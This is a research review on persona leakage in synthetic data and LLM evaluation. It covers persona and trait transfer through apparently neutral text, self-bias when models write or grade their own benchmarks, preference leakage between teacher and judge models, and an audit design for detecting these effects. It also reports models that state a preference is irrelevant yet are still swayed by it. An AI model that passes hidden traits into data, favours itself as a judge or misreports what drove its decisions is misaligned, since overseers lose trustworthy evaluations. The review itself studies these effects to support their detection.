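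The LessWrong post *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* (Radmard, 2025) tested whether such answers could carry a persona into a new conversation. Models answered safety questions under a prompt that made them either careful or harmful on one subject, such as medicine or finance, and then answered nonsense questions such as "Would teaspoons whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami?" The nonsense answers differed enough to identify the earlier persona. Radmard put the questions and answers into a new conversation without the persona prompt and measured whether the model gave harmful advice a higher probability than it did after random answers to the same questions.

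The trait passed through the data in most cases when the answers came from a harmful persona. With Mistral Small 24B, the effect extended across subjects, but it reversed when Radmard removed the persona prompt before the nonsense questions and left the harmful advice in place. With Llama 3.1 8B, only answers collected after medical advice affected every subject, and financial advice hardly changed.

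This is much weaker evidence than the number experiments. Radmard selected the questions that best separated the personas, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary text would have this effect. Radmard also measured changes in the probability of answers written in advance, which might not change what a user would see. LessWrong's moderators rejected the post under a general quality rule for writing about AI, but didn't identify a particular error.

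The mechanism also differs from subliminal learning because the model's weights don't change. The model seems to infer from the earlier answers what kind of speaker to continue as, and the effect disappears in a new conversation without those answers.

### What a content filter can guarantee

Filtering training data works well when a model has to read something to learn it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents that might contain knowledge relevant to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the remaining data. The models lacked that knowledge, resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach it, and showed no measured loss in other abilities. They could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt.

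Verbal habits such as the goblins at OpenAI are similar, because a student can't copy an example it never sees. Even then, the filter has to catch indirect references. In one of Tang and colleagues' setups, the students wrote their own training text, and filtering with a long word list removed about a quarter of it. A language model then judged that 0.29% of the remaining passages explicitly referred to the animal, which was close to the 0.09% for control students but still higher.

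Such a filter can't guarantee that the student won't acquire the trait. It checks each example separately, while a preference for certain numbers is visible only across thousands of examples. It also can't remove anything from the teacher's probabilities. In the setup where students wrote their own text, they learned from the teacher's probability for every next token, including the animal's name, even though the text didn't contain it. Preferences transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models trained this way. Excluding animal names from the probabilities the student learned from reduced transfer sharply, but some remained between copies of the same model.

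Testing the teacher doesn't reliably show how much of a preference it will pass on either. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with about equally strong preferences could pass on very different amounts, depending on how their own training documents had expressed the preference. Choosing a teacher from a different model family than the student's should greatly reduce transfer through numbers, but Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between families through filtered ordinary prose. Prose can suggest a preference without naming it, so some of that transfer may come from meaning that the filters missed.

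## Whether one model can write neutral tests and training data

A persona can enter generated data in three ways. A developer may assign personas on purpose, so that repeated requests for a question don't all produce the same one. A persona or stored preference may be left in the prompt from other work. Or the model may have a character from its training that appears under every prompt.

What counts as neutral data depends on where the persona comes from. If the prompt contains a leftover persona, neutral data is what the same model would have written without it. Deliberate personas are supposed to change individual examples, so neutrality depends on whether the whole collection covers the subject or population it should. A character trained into the model can't be removed by deleting a prompt, so a developer can only compare the model's data with data from other models or from people.

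### Which distortions change a ranking

Suppose one system would score 70 on a fair test and another 68. If the test favors the weaker system and adds 3 points to its score alone, that system wins with 71. Adding 3 points to both scores leaves the order unchanged, as does a judge who is equally stricter with both systems. A leftover persona that puts cats into half the word problems would therefore not distort the comparison, unless one system is worse at word problems about cats.

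Distortions matter more in training data than in tests. When a test compares two systems, subtracting one score from the other can cancel a distortion that affects both. Training has no such comparison, and a student model learns from whatever the examples contain, including the distortion.

### Self-bias in generated tests

Self-bias is the advantage a model gains when it wrote the test or does the scoring. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured it for tests that models write themselves. Because tests differ in difficulty, they divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a set of reference models. Self-bias is then

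$$B = R_{\text{own test}} - R_{\text{human test}},$$

where $R$ is this relative accuracy. If a model scores 66% on its own test and the reference models average 60%, $R$ is 1.10. If the same model is exactly average on a test written by people, its self-bias is 0.10.

Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrote questions and answer keys modelled on two human-written benchmarks. Their average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. Because the same seven served as the reference models, a gain for one lowered the results of the other six, by about 0.017 each in mathematics. If average accuracy were 60%, a model that wrote a mathematics test would gain about 7 percentage points on its competitors.

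The human-written tests are an imperfect baseline. Some models did worse on generated tests whichever model wrote them, and the researchers attribute this to human-written questions in those models' training data. This inflates those models' scores on the human-written tests, which makes their self-bias look smaller than it is and other models' self-bias look larger.

To find the causes, Yuan and colleagues changed one part of a test at a time. When a model only reworded human-written mathematics questions, its advantage was 0.021. When it chose the questions but OpenAI's o3-mini reworded and answered them, the advantage was 0.025. When it supplied only the answer key for human-written questions, the advantage was 0.092. These figures add up to more than the total advantage, so the effects overlap, but the answer key matters most. According to o3-mini, about one answer in eight was wrong,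 and a model that repeats a mistake when it takes the test gets credit for it.

The researchers also tried to remove the bias. They pooled the models' lists of topics, had the models reword one another's questions, and had each model check its answer key against the others' answers. They then combined tests from several models.

| Mathematics test | Self-bias | Correlation with human-written test |
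| --- | --- | --- |
| One model writes everything | 0.121 | 0.79 |
| Shared topics, rewording and checked answers | 0.100 | 0.84 |
| The same, in equal parts from several models | 0.022 | 0.92 |
| The same, with weighted parts | 0.014 | 0.94 |

The method gives more weight to models whose tests produce results similar to the combined test's. This changes the combined test, so the method recalculates the weights until they stop changing. Across all tasks and both ways of generating questions, the full method reduced self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009 and raised the correlation from 0.655 to 0.833, but used about 30% more tokens.

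Most of the improvement comes from combining models, and part of that is arithmetic. If every model writes an equal share of the questions, each has an advantage on its own share, and these advantages largely cancel. A model that wrote none of the questions could still be at a slight disadvantage. Mistakes that all the models make don't cancel, and weighting by agreement can't detect them. Writing more questions didn't help by itself. When each model wrote an equal share, self-bias stayed at 0.021 as the number of questions per subtask increased from 50 to 200.

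### Writing the test and scoring it

Tasks like translation have many acceptable answers, so they can't be scored with an answer key, and the model that writes the test often scores it too. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, separated the two roles. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages, including Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that wrote the texts scored the translations. The table gives each translator's average rank, where 1 is best.

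| Translator | Gemini's benchmark | GPT-4.1's benchmark | Claude's benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own benchmark. Xu and colleagues define self-bias here as a model's rank on its own benchmark minus its average rank on the other two models' benchmarks, so a negative number means that the model ranks higher on its own. Self-bias was −0.26 for Gemini, −0.29 for GPT-4.1 and −0.55 for Claude.

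When a separate translation metric did the scoring, so that only the writing of the test could cause bias, the figures shrank to −0.12, −0.24 and −0.09. When the models scored translations of human-written texts instead, the figures were −0.30, −0.44 and −0.30. The researchers conclude that the two biases compound. Claude's results fit this well, but GPT-4.1 was more biased when it only scored than when it also wrote the test, possibly because the texts differed between the two settings.

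The definition also overstates self-bias. Suppose three equally good models each rank themselves first and order the other two at random. Each model gets rank 1 from itself and an average rank of 2.5 from the others, so its measured bias is −1.5. Its true average rank is 2, so it ranks itself only 1 place too high. The other half point comes from its competitors ranking themselves first.

The bias from writing the test seems to come from repetitive text. In Aymara and Bemba, 22.3% of Gemini's texts were highly repetitive, and the models translated their own repetitive texts better than their competitors did. Choosing the 50 most varied of the 200 texts, instead of 50 at random, changed this bias from −0.21 to −0.17 for Gemini, from −0.24 to −0.20 for GPT-4.1, and from −0.05 to +0.05 for Claude. When the models wrote in English and translated into Aymara or Bemba, the self-bias from both jobs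 together was at most 0.15 in either direction.

The researchers found a similar pattern with ordinary chatbot requests. They describe self-bias in English as near zero, which is true of Gemini and Claude but not of GPT-4.1. Its self-bias was −0.21 in English and −0.22 in Bemba, so being good at English made little difference.

### When the judge and the training data share a source

A model acting as a judge can also favour a model trained on its answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 requests, then trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the trained models against each other.

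The preference leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate from its own teacher exceeds the average of its win rates from its own teacher and the rival teacher. If each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins and the rival gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is (60 − 50)/50, or 20%. For students based on Mistral 7B, the score was 23.6% between GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% between Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% between GPT-4o and Llama. The larger students, based on Qwen 2.5 14B, showed the same pattern. All the clear leakage therefore involves Gemini, a narrower result than the "widespread" problem the paper describes.

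The score fell as the judge became less closely related to the teacher. In the GPT-4o and Gemini comparison, it was 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series and 2.8% when they were older related models. The score also depended on how the student learned from the teachers. It was 23.6% after training on the teachers' answers, 5.2% after training on their preferences between pairs of answers, and −2.7% when the student had no training but had a few of a teacher's answers in its prompt.

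Unlike subliminal learning, this effect doesn't need a hidden signal. A small classifier could tell the three teachers' students apart 82.4% of the time, although the judges were close to chance when asked to recognise their own students. Leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, and to 9.8% when their formatting was removed.

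In a second test, which used human judgments as the reference, GPT-4's errors favored its students more often than they went against them, by 17.8 points. Paraphrasing the answers didn't help, leaving the gap at 18.7 points, and a warning in the prompt left it at 18.3. Adjusting the scores, using a separate set of examples to estimate the bias, reduced the gap to 7.3.

A model judging answers may appear to favour its own because they are better, or because the question is too hard for it to mark. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes comparing a judge's votes for its own wrong answers with its votes for equally wrong answers from a model of similar ability, and counting only the excess as self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten recent judges ranged from scoring their own work 1.09 points higher than others' work to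 scoring it 0.90 points lower. Three significantly favoured their own work and two favoured others', but the apparent self-preference disappeared after the researchers controlled for other differences.

### What self-bias says about personas

Yuan, Xu, Li and their colleagues didn't assign a persona to any of the models that wrote tests or training data. Their results show that the choice of model matters, but not that a persona is the reason. Repeating a mistake from an answer key and writing repetitive Bemba both have little to do with character.

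Preference leakage is more closely related to personas, because tone and formatting are a large part of what people recognise as a model's default persona. But a model's style also depends on its training text and on how developers rewarded long or neatly formatted answers. A direct test would have one model write two sets of questions, one with a persona and one without, and check whether the gap in scores between the tested systems changes.

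A leftover persona can clearly matter for training data, as the owl-loving teacher's number lists showed. The case that it also matters for tests combines two well-supported findings, that personas change what a model writes and that what a model writes can favour some systems. These findings don't establish how often a leftover persona would change a ranking.

### Personas as a source of variety

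Deliberately assigned personas can make generated data much better. For *PiKa*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o thousands of personas, mostly specialists, and had it write one demanding request for each. It then wrote several answers to each request with the persona removed, so the persona could affect the answers only through the request. A reward model, which scores answers, picked the best one.

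The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on 10,000 examples made this way and on 10,000 made without personas. The win rates come from comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo.

| | With personas | Without personas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difficulty of requests (1 to 10) | 7.39 | 3.11 |
| Distance to the most similar request | 0.497 | 0.023 |
| Win rate, adjusted for length | 31.0% | 13.8% |
| Win rate, unadjusted | 30.3% | 15.5% |

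A distance of 0.023 means nearly every request had a close copy. Removing the personas seems to have removed the main source of variety, and the experiment didn't replace it with another, such as a list of topics. Magpie-Pro, a dataset that other researchers generated without personas, has an average distance of 0.598, higher than PiKa's, so a model can produce varied data without personas.

Much of the gain came from the requests being harder. When Yin and colleagues rewrote the persona-based requests to lower their difficulty to 2.91, the length-adjusted win rate fell to 21.9%. That is well above the 13.8% without personas, but the unadjusted rate was 15.0%, slightly below the 15.5% without them. The extra variety therefore appears to have helped, beyond making the requests harder, only when win rates are adjusted for length.

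GPT-4o also judged most of these comparisons, so it was scoring students trained on its own output. This matters little for comparing students trained with and without personas, because leakage should affect both about equally. It could matter more where the researchers replaced GPT-4o with Llama 3 70B as the generator and the adjusted win rate fell to 14.6%. They attribute the drop to weaker answers. This is plausible because Li and colleagues found almost no leakage between GPT-4o and a later Llama model.

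Other evidence suggests that personas make synthetic text more varied, but still less varied than human writing. In *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data* (2024), adding personas to the prompts used to generate pre-training data made the data more varied and improved the models trained on it. But *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (2025) found that persona-based requests were less varied than human-written ones on every measure it used.

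Nvidia's Nemotron-Personas bases its mix of people on official statistics. As Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026) explain in *NeMo Data Designer*, a statistical model first draws realistic combinations of attributes such as age, education and location from census tables. A language model then writes a description of a person to fit each combination. The American set has a million records and covers more than 560 occupations. When a language model generated the population on its own, it failed to reproduce even the distribution of ages.

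Nvidia used these personas in training its Nemotron 3 Nano and Super models, and the research institute Ai2 used them to generate about 220,000 instruction examples for each training mixture of Olmo 3 Think. These uses show that developers find the personas practical, but they don't isolate what the personas contribute. For example, the Japanese company NTT DATA expanded 450 legal examples into more than 138,000, and its model's accuracy rose from 15.3% to 79.3%, but much of that gain may come from having more legal examples. Greco and colleagues also warn that filtering can remove rare or difficult cases, so a dataset that was balanced when the model wrote it can be skewed when a student model trains on it.

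### Personas that models invent

The distortions can be extreme when the model itself chooses the population. Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, gave five models the same 826 completed personality questionnaires and asked them to describe the person behind each one. Nothing in the questionnaires indicated race, but GPT-4o described 99% of the people as white. It described 26% of them as women, while GPT-3.5 described 91% as women.

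The researchers then changed the answers to give the highest score for psychoticism, a trait associated with being cold and unconventional. The share of LGBTQ+ people rose from 30% to 94% in GPT-4o's population and stayed below 1% in GPT-3.5's. A developer who asks for a wide range of personalities could therefore also get a stereotype about sexuality, and which stereotype depends on the model. GPT-4o had filled in the questionnaires while simulating a group of students who were mostly women and about 19 years old, so the skew towards young people isn't clearly an error.

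Simulated people can become less representative as a model adds detail to their descriptions. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025), simulated American voters moved further left as a language model wrote more of their descriptions, until every state voted Democratic in the simulated 2024 election. The same shift appeared in simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections, whose results the models had probably seen in training. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) also rejects the idea that simulating people one at a time produces a realistic population.

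*Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 persona studies from leading conferences and found that only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative. 43% targeted an unspecified general population, and 60% tested the personas in artificial settings unlike real use. A study's personas can be representative without the study discussing whether they are, and few of these studies were about generating training data. But a reader can't judge whether a set of personas is balanced without knowing whom it should represent, so the paper's checklist starts with the task and the population.

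### Whether the default persona is neutral

Removing a persona gives a baseline, but not necessarily balanced output. Judges without a profile matched White and college-educated annotators best, and GPT-4o without personas wrote easy requests that were nearly identical. Self-bias and preference leakage also appeared without an assigned persona. The default persona is therefore also a possible source of bias, and it is harder to notice than an assigned one because no prompt describes it.

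Assigning personas doesn't remove a model's bias from the questions it writes, since the same model decides what a geologist or a Texan would ask. Some biases also don't come from a persona. If a model's answer key is wrong because the model can't do the mathematics, a different persona won't correct it.

One model can be neutral enough to write tests for some comparisons. Xu and colleagues' three models all ranked three weaker open models in the same order on Bemba, because the differences in quality were large. A model shouldn't decide close comparisons that include itself, related models or models trained on its outputs, and someone else should check its answers.

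Training data from a single model is harder to defend as neutral than tests are, because the student can learn the generator's habits, including habits that would cancel out when test results are compared. Using several generators dilutes the habits peculiar to one of them, but not those they share. Models that learned from similar text, or from one another, probably share many habits.

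## How to check a generation or scoring pipeline for leakage

Suppose a company runs a tutoring assistant whose system prompt describes a cheerful tutor who loves cats. To choose a new model for the service, a team has this assistant write maths questions and score five candidate models' answers. The team needs to know whether the persona changes the questions, the scores or the ranking of the candidates.

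The source of leakage is easier to find by running four versions of the pipeline: with the persona in both stages, in neither, only during writing, and only during scoring. Comparing just the first two could reveal a difference but not which stage caused it. If the ranking changes when only the scorer has the persona, rewriting the questions won't help.

### Matching the prompts

All four versions need the same topics, difficulty levels and model settings, and the scoring comparison should use exactly the same answers. The team should also write about five wordings of the persona prompt and five of the neutral one, and spread the tasks over them. If results vary as much among the neutral wordings as between the persona and the baseline, the team has no good evidence of leakage. The extra wordings add little work because the total number of outputs can stay the same. But five wordings of each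 prompt is still a small sample, however many outputs the team generates.

The way a prompt conveys a persona can change a study's conclusion. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of conveying a user's age, gender or ethnicity to seven models. Four used a name or an explicit statement, in either the system prompt or the user's message. The other two used earlier conversations, written by people or by language models. The models produced 10.5 million answers to 1,666 questions on subjects such as medical symptoms, salaries and personal disputes.

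Results under different cues were highly correlated (0.91 to 0.96), but the differences between groups of users were much less consistent. Weeber and colleagues tested 24 combinations of task and demographic variable. They found significant differences between groups in 20 when the user's message stated the attribute, in 9 with human conversations, and in 1 when the system prompt gave only a name. A study that used only one of these cues could therefore have reported bias in nearly every combination or almost none, depending on the cue.

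These counts don't measure the size of the differences, and with so many answers even small differences can be statistically significant. Each group also had only five conversations, and the researchers didn't match their topics, so some differences may come from the topics. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), which included GPT-5.2, supports the main finding. The tutoring team should therefore test the persona exactly as its product delivers it, and treat other cues as extra checks.

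### How many outputs the team needs

Suppose that 70% of questions written with the neutral prompt pass a quality check, and the team wants to detect a drop to 68.5%. The number of independent outputs it needs per condition is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.685 \times 0.315)}{0.015^2} \approx 15{,}000.$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of this size. Detecting larger changes takes far fewer outputs. A drop from 70% to 65% takes about 1,400 per condition.

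Using the same tasks in both conditions also reduces the number. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each question, because much of the variation in scores comes from some questions being harder than others. For pass-or-fail results, the calculation depends on $d$, the share of tasks that pass in one condition and fail in the other:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(d - 0.015^2)}{0.015^2}.$$

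If the two conditions disagree on 10% of tasks, the team needs about 3,500 tasks, each run twice. If the results were unrelated, the conditions would disagree on 42.6% of tasks, and pairing would not reduce the number of runs needed. In the experiment on developers' backgrounds, Gemini's results differed between conditions on about 10% of tasks, so the experiment's 1,055 programming problems could reliably detect only drops of about 2.8 points or more. The average drop the researchers reported was smaller than that.

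Pairing works best for scoring, where the judge grades the same answer twice. It helps less with writing questions, because two questions about fractions may have little in common besides their topic.

Running one task many times is less informative than running many different tasks, because repeats of the same task tend to give similar results. If a task is unusually easy, all its repeats will tend to pass. With $k$ repeats per task and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the variance of the average is $1 + (k-1)\rho$ times what it would be for independent results. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of code editing with 13 repeats per task, this factor ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, so the 13 repeats were only as informative as between one and about five independent results.

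Repeating questions averages out the randomness in a model's answers. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, increasing the answers per question from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. By the same formula, unlimited repeats would only lower it to 6.6 points, because there are still only 198 questions. Using several questions based on the same passage also limits precision. Accounting for this tripled the standard error on one reading test.

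### Mentions, quality and decisions

The team should count visible mentions first, because a keyword search for cats takes almost no time. But a search can't find information that the persona caused the model to leave out. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) reports that stored preferences can silently remove important information from answers to unrelated questions. To catch these omissions, the team needs a list of what each output should contain, which takes much longer to prepare.

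Reducing mentions of a user's profile can also leave its other effects in place. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a prompt that made models first consider whether they needed the profile. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant personal references rose from 15.6 to 91.0. But GPT-5.4-mini's score on a measure of whether the profile narrowed its answers rose only from 39.1 to 45.4, compared with 86.5 without a profile.

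To assess quality, the team should check whether each question has a solution, whether the answer key is correct and how hard the question is. A program can check many maths answers, but people will have to review a sample for clarity. Checking questions one at a time won't reveal a lack of variety, such as forty good questions that are all about sharing a pizza.

The team should calculate the average change in decisions and also count the changes in each direction. These decisions include whether an answer passes, what grade it gets and which of two answers wins. The team shouldn't rely on asking the model whether the persona affected its decision.

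*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether giving a simulated user a trait, such as seeking or avoiding risk, changes the model's unrelated choices, such as the colour of a phone case. In the main test, with five open models, the prompt said that the user had no preference on the unrelated matter. Changing the main trait still shifted the probability of the unrelated choice by more than 15 points in 38% to 76% of 477 test cases, depending on the model.

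In a separate set of 800 comparisons, the models reported with at least 90% accuracy that the user had no such preference, but still shifted their choices in 515. A judge could similarly report that cats are irrelevant to a grade and still be affected by the persona.

### Stability of multiple-choice answers

On multiple-choice questions, accuracy alone can hide a lot of change. Guerra-Solano and Li (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, propose three measures of instability. They tested 41 personas across 48 combinations of four persona wordings, four task wordings and three temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's answers are).

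Accuracy instability is the average absolute difference in a persona's accuracy between two settings. Ranking instability starts with the standard deviation of a persona's rank across settings, weighted by how far apart the personas' accuracies are in each setting. The researchers average this over personas and multiply it by the average weight, so the result has no natural unit. Question instability measures whether a persona gets the same questions right each time. If $C_{p,s}$ is the set of questions that persona $p$ answers correctly in setting $s$, and $P$ is the set of personas, it is

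$$I_Q = 1 - \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \frac{\left|\bigcap_s C_{p,s}\right|}{\left|\bigcup_s C_{p,s}\right|}.$$

If a persona answers 80 questions correctly in at least one setting and 60 of them in every setting, its instability is 1 − 60/80, or 25%.

| Model | Mean accuracy | Accuracy instability | Ranking instability | Question instability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35.1% | 3.7 points | 18.8 | 99.96% |
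| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 3.0 points | 5.8 | 78.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43.7% | 6.6 points | 14.3 | 98.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.8% | 1.0 points | 4.5 | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.7% | 1.6 points | 4.8 | 52.8% |

Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy usually changed by only about one percentage point between settings. But of the questions it answered correctly at least once with a given persona, it answered only about 42% correctly every time. Which personas scored best and worst also differed between a stable setting and an unstable one.

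Question instability looks alarming partly because it rises with the number of settings. If the settings were independent, a question that a model gets right 95% of the time would be right in all 48 settings only 8.5% of the time. All three measures also include changes unrelated to the persona, and task wording mattered more than persona wording or temperature. The tutoring team should therefore also calculate the measures for the neutral prompt and compare the results. The full design requires nearly ten million answers per model, but one persona, one baseline and a few settings would be enough here.

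*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* found that reordering a questionnaire could greatly change a model's measured personality, so both conditions should use the same question order.

### Outside judges and rankings

The team should have judges from at least two other model families score the same answers, without a persona and without knowing which version of the pipeline produced the questions. One outside judge isn't enough, because when Ji and colleagues tried this, the measured effect of a role on factual correctness changed sign between judge families. If the outside judges disagree about the direction of an effect, people need to grade a sample. Agreement doesn't rule out a bias that all the judges share.

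The extra judging is fairly cheap. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a separate judge model to score 500 test cases for each model tested, which cost roughly $5 to $7 per model. At that rate, judging both versions of 3,500 tasks would cost about $70 to $98.

Next, the team should rank the five candidates under each version, compare the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, and check whether the winner changes. It also needs a second neutral run, since close candidates can swap places by chance. If the two neutral rankings agree no better with each other than with the persona ranking, the persona isn't a good explanation for the swaps.

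Models often score close together, even on large tests. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed the published scores of nine models on a test with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models weren't significant. A paired test might have separated more of the models, but it needs results for individual questions, which weren't public. The tutoring team will have question-level results for its own test and can use Chandrahas's free software to run the paired tests and corrections. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired approach to more than two models.

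Comparing rankings takes almost no extra work once the scores exist, but a stable order for these five candidates doesn't guarantee that a sixth would also rank consistently. The comparison also can't detect self-bias; that would require questions and answer keys from another source.

### Training a student on each version

If the team will use the questions as training data, it should also train one small student model on the persona version and another on the neutral version. A third student, trained on a second neutral set, shows how much two students differ without any persona. All students need the same number of examples and the same training settings. With three random seeds each, that makes nine training runs, and this check probably takes the most compute of any in the audit.

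The team should test the students for mentions, quality and decisions, both under their usual prompt and under others. The small students should come from the same model family as the final student, and ideally share its starting weights, since hidden preferences pass most easily between closely related models. Even then, small students can fail to show effects that appear only in larger ones, as emergent misalignment often does. If the persona carries over, the simplest remedy is to regenerate the data without it. Persona-preserving regularization and training only the later layers may limit the spread, but they leave the persona in the data.

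### Removing, isolating or ignoring the persona

Removing the persona from the prompt makes the pipeline the same as the neutral baseline, so the prompt can no longer cause a leak. The tutoring team loses nothing by doing this, since a love of cats doesn't help the model write questions about fractions. Irrelevant details are harder to remove when the prompt mixes them with information the task needs.

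Hannoon and colleagues compared remedies for that harder case. They gave seven models stored memories about a user and measured how often irrelevant memories affected the answer and how often the models failed to use helpful ones.

| Memories in the prompt | Leakage | Failures to use helpful memories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All, in one list | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| All, grouped by subject | about 47% | 20.7% |
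| Only those similar to the question | 24.4% | 71.3% |
| All, with an instruction to ignore them unless clearly needed | 28.1% | 31.6% |
| Grouped, with the same instruction | 25.4% | 30.7% |

Filtering and the instruction reduced leakage by similar amounts, and the difference may not be meaningful with 200 leakage test cases. But filtering also removed many helpful memories, while the instruction kept most of their benefit, which favours the instruction for a personal assistant. None of the memories help a team that writes tests, so it can delete them all.

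Instructions to ignore something were less reliable in Köprü and colleagues' tests of expression leakage. The wording also makes a large difference. Ren and colleagues tried several instructions on 31 combinations of model, persona and task where a persona had leaked. They counted a leak as contained if the instruction removed at least 70% of it and kept most of the persona's intended effect. An instruction that only forbade the influence contained 5 of the 31 leaks, and one that limited the persona to certain decisions contained 13. Adding a default for everything else, such as "ordinary, understated preferences", raised this to 23.

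The default works by giving the model something else to follow, so it replaces one leaning with another. Its effect also fades in some models. In ten-turn conversations, the combined instruction reduced leakage in all eight models tested, but kept it below 5 points throughout in only three. In GPT-5.5, leakage rose from zero at the start to 20 points at the fifth turn.

A fresh context leaves out both the persona in the system prompt and any earlier messages written in character. This is the same as removing the persona from the system prompt if the pipeline makes a separate call for each question, but not if the assistant writes questions in the middle of a tutoring session, where its earlier answers could carry the persona into the questions. Hannoon and colleagues didn't test a fresh context, so their results can't show how it compares with filtering or an instruction.

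Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried something similar by having models answer without a persona and then revise the answer with one. Like the researchers' instruction to disregard irrelevant attributes, this helped only the models with at least 70 billion parameters. But the revision brings the persona back, and the tutoring team could keep the first answer instead. To find out whether a fresh context is worth the trouble, the team could add a version to the audit that deletes the persona but keeps the earlier tutoring conversation.
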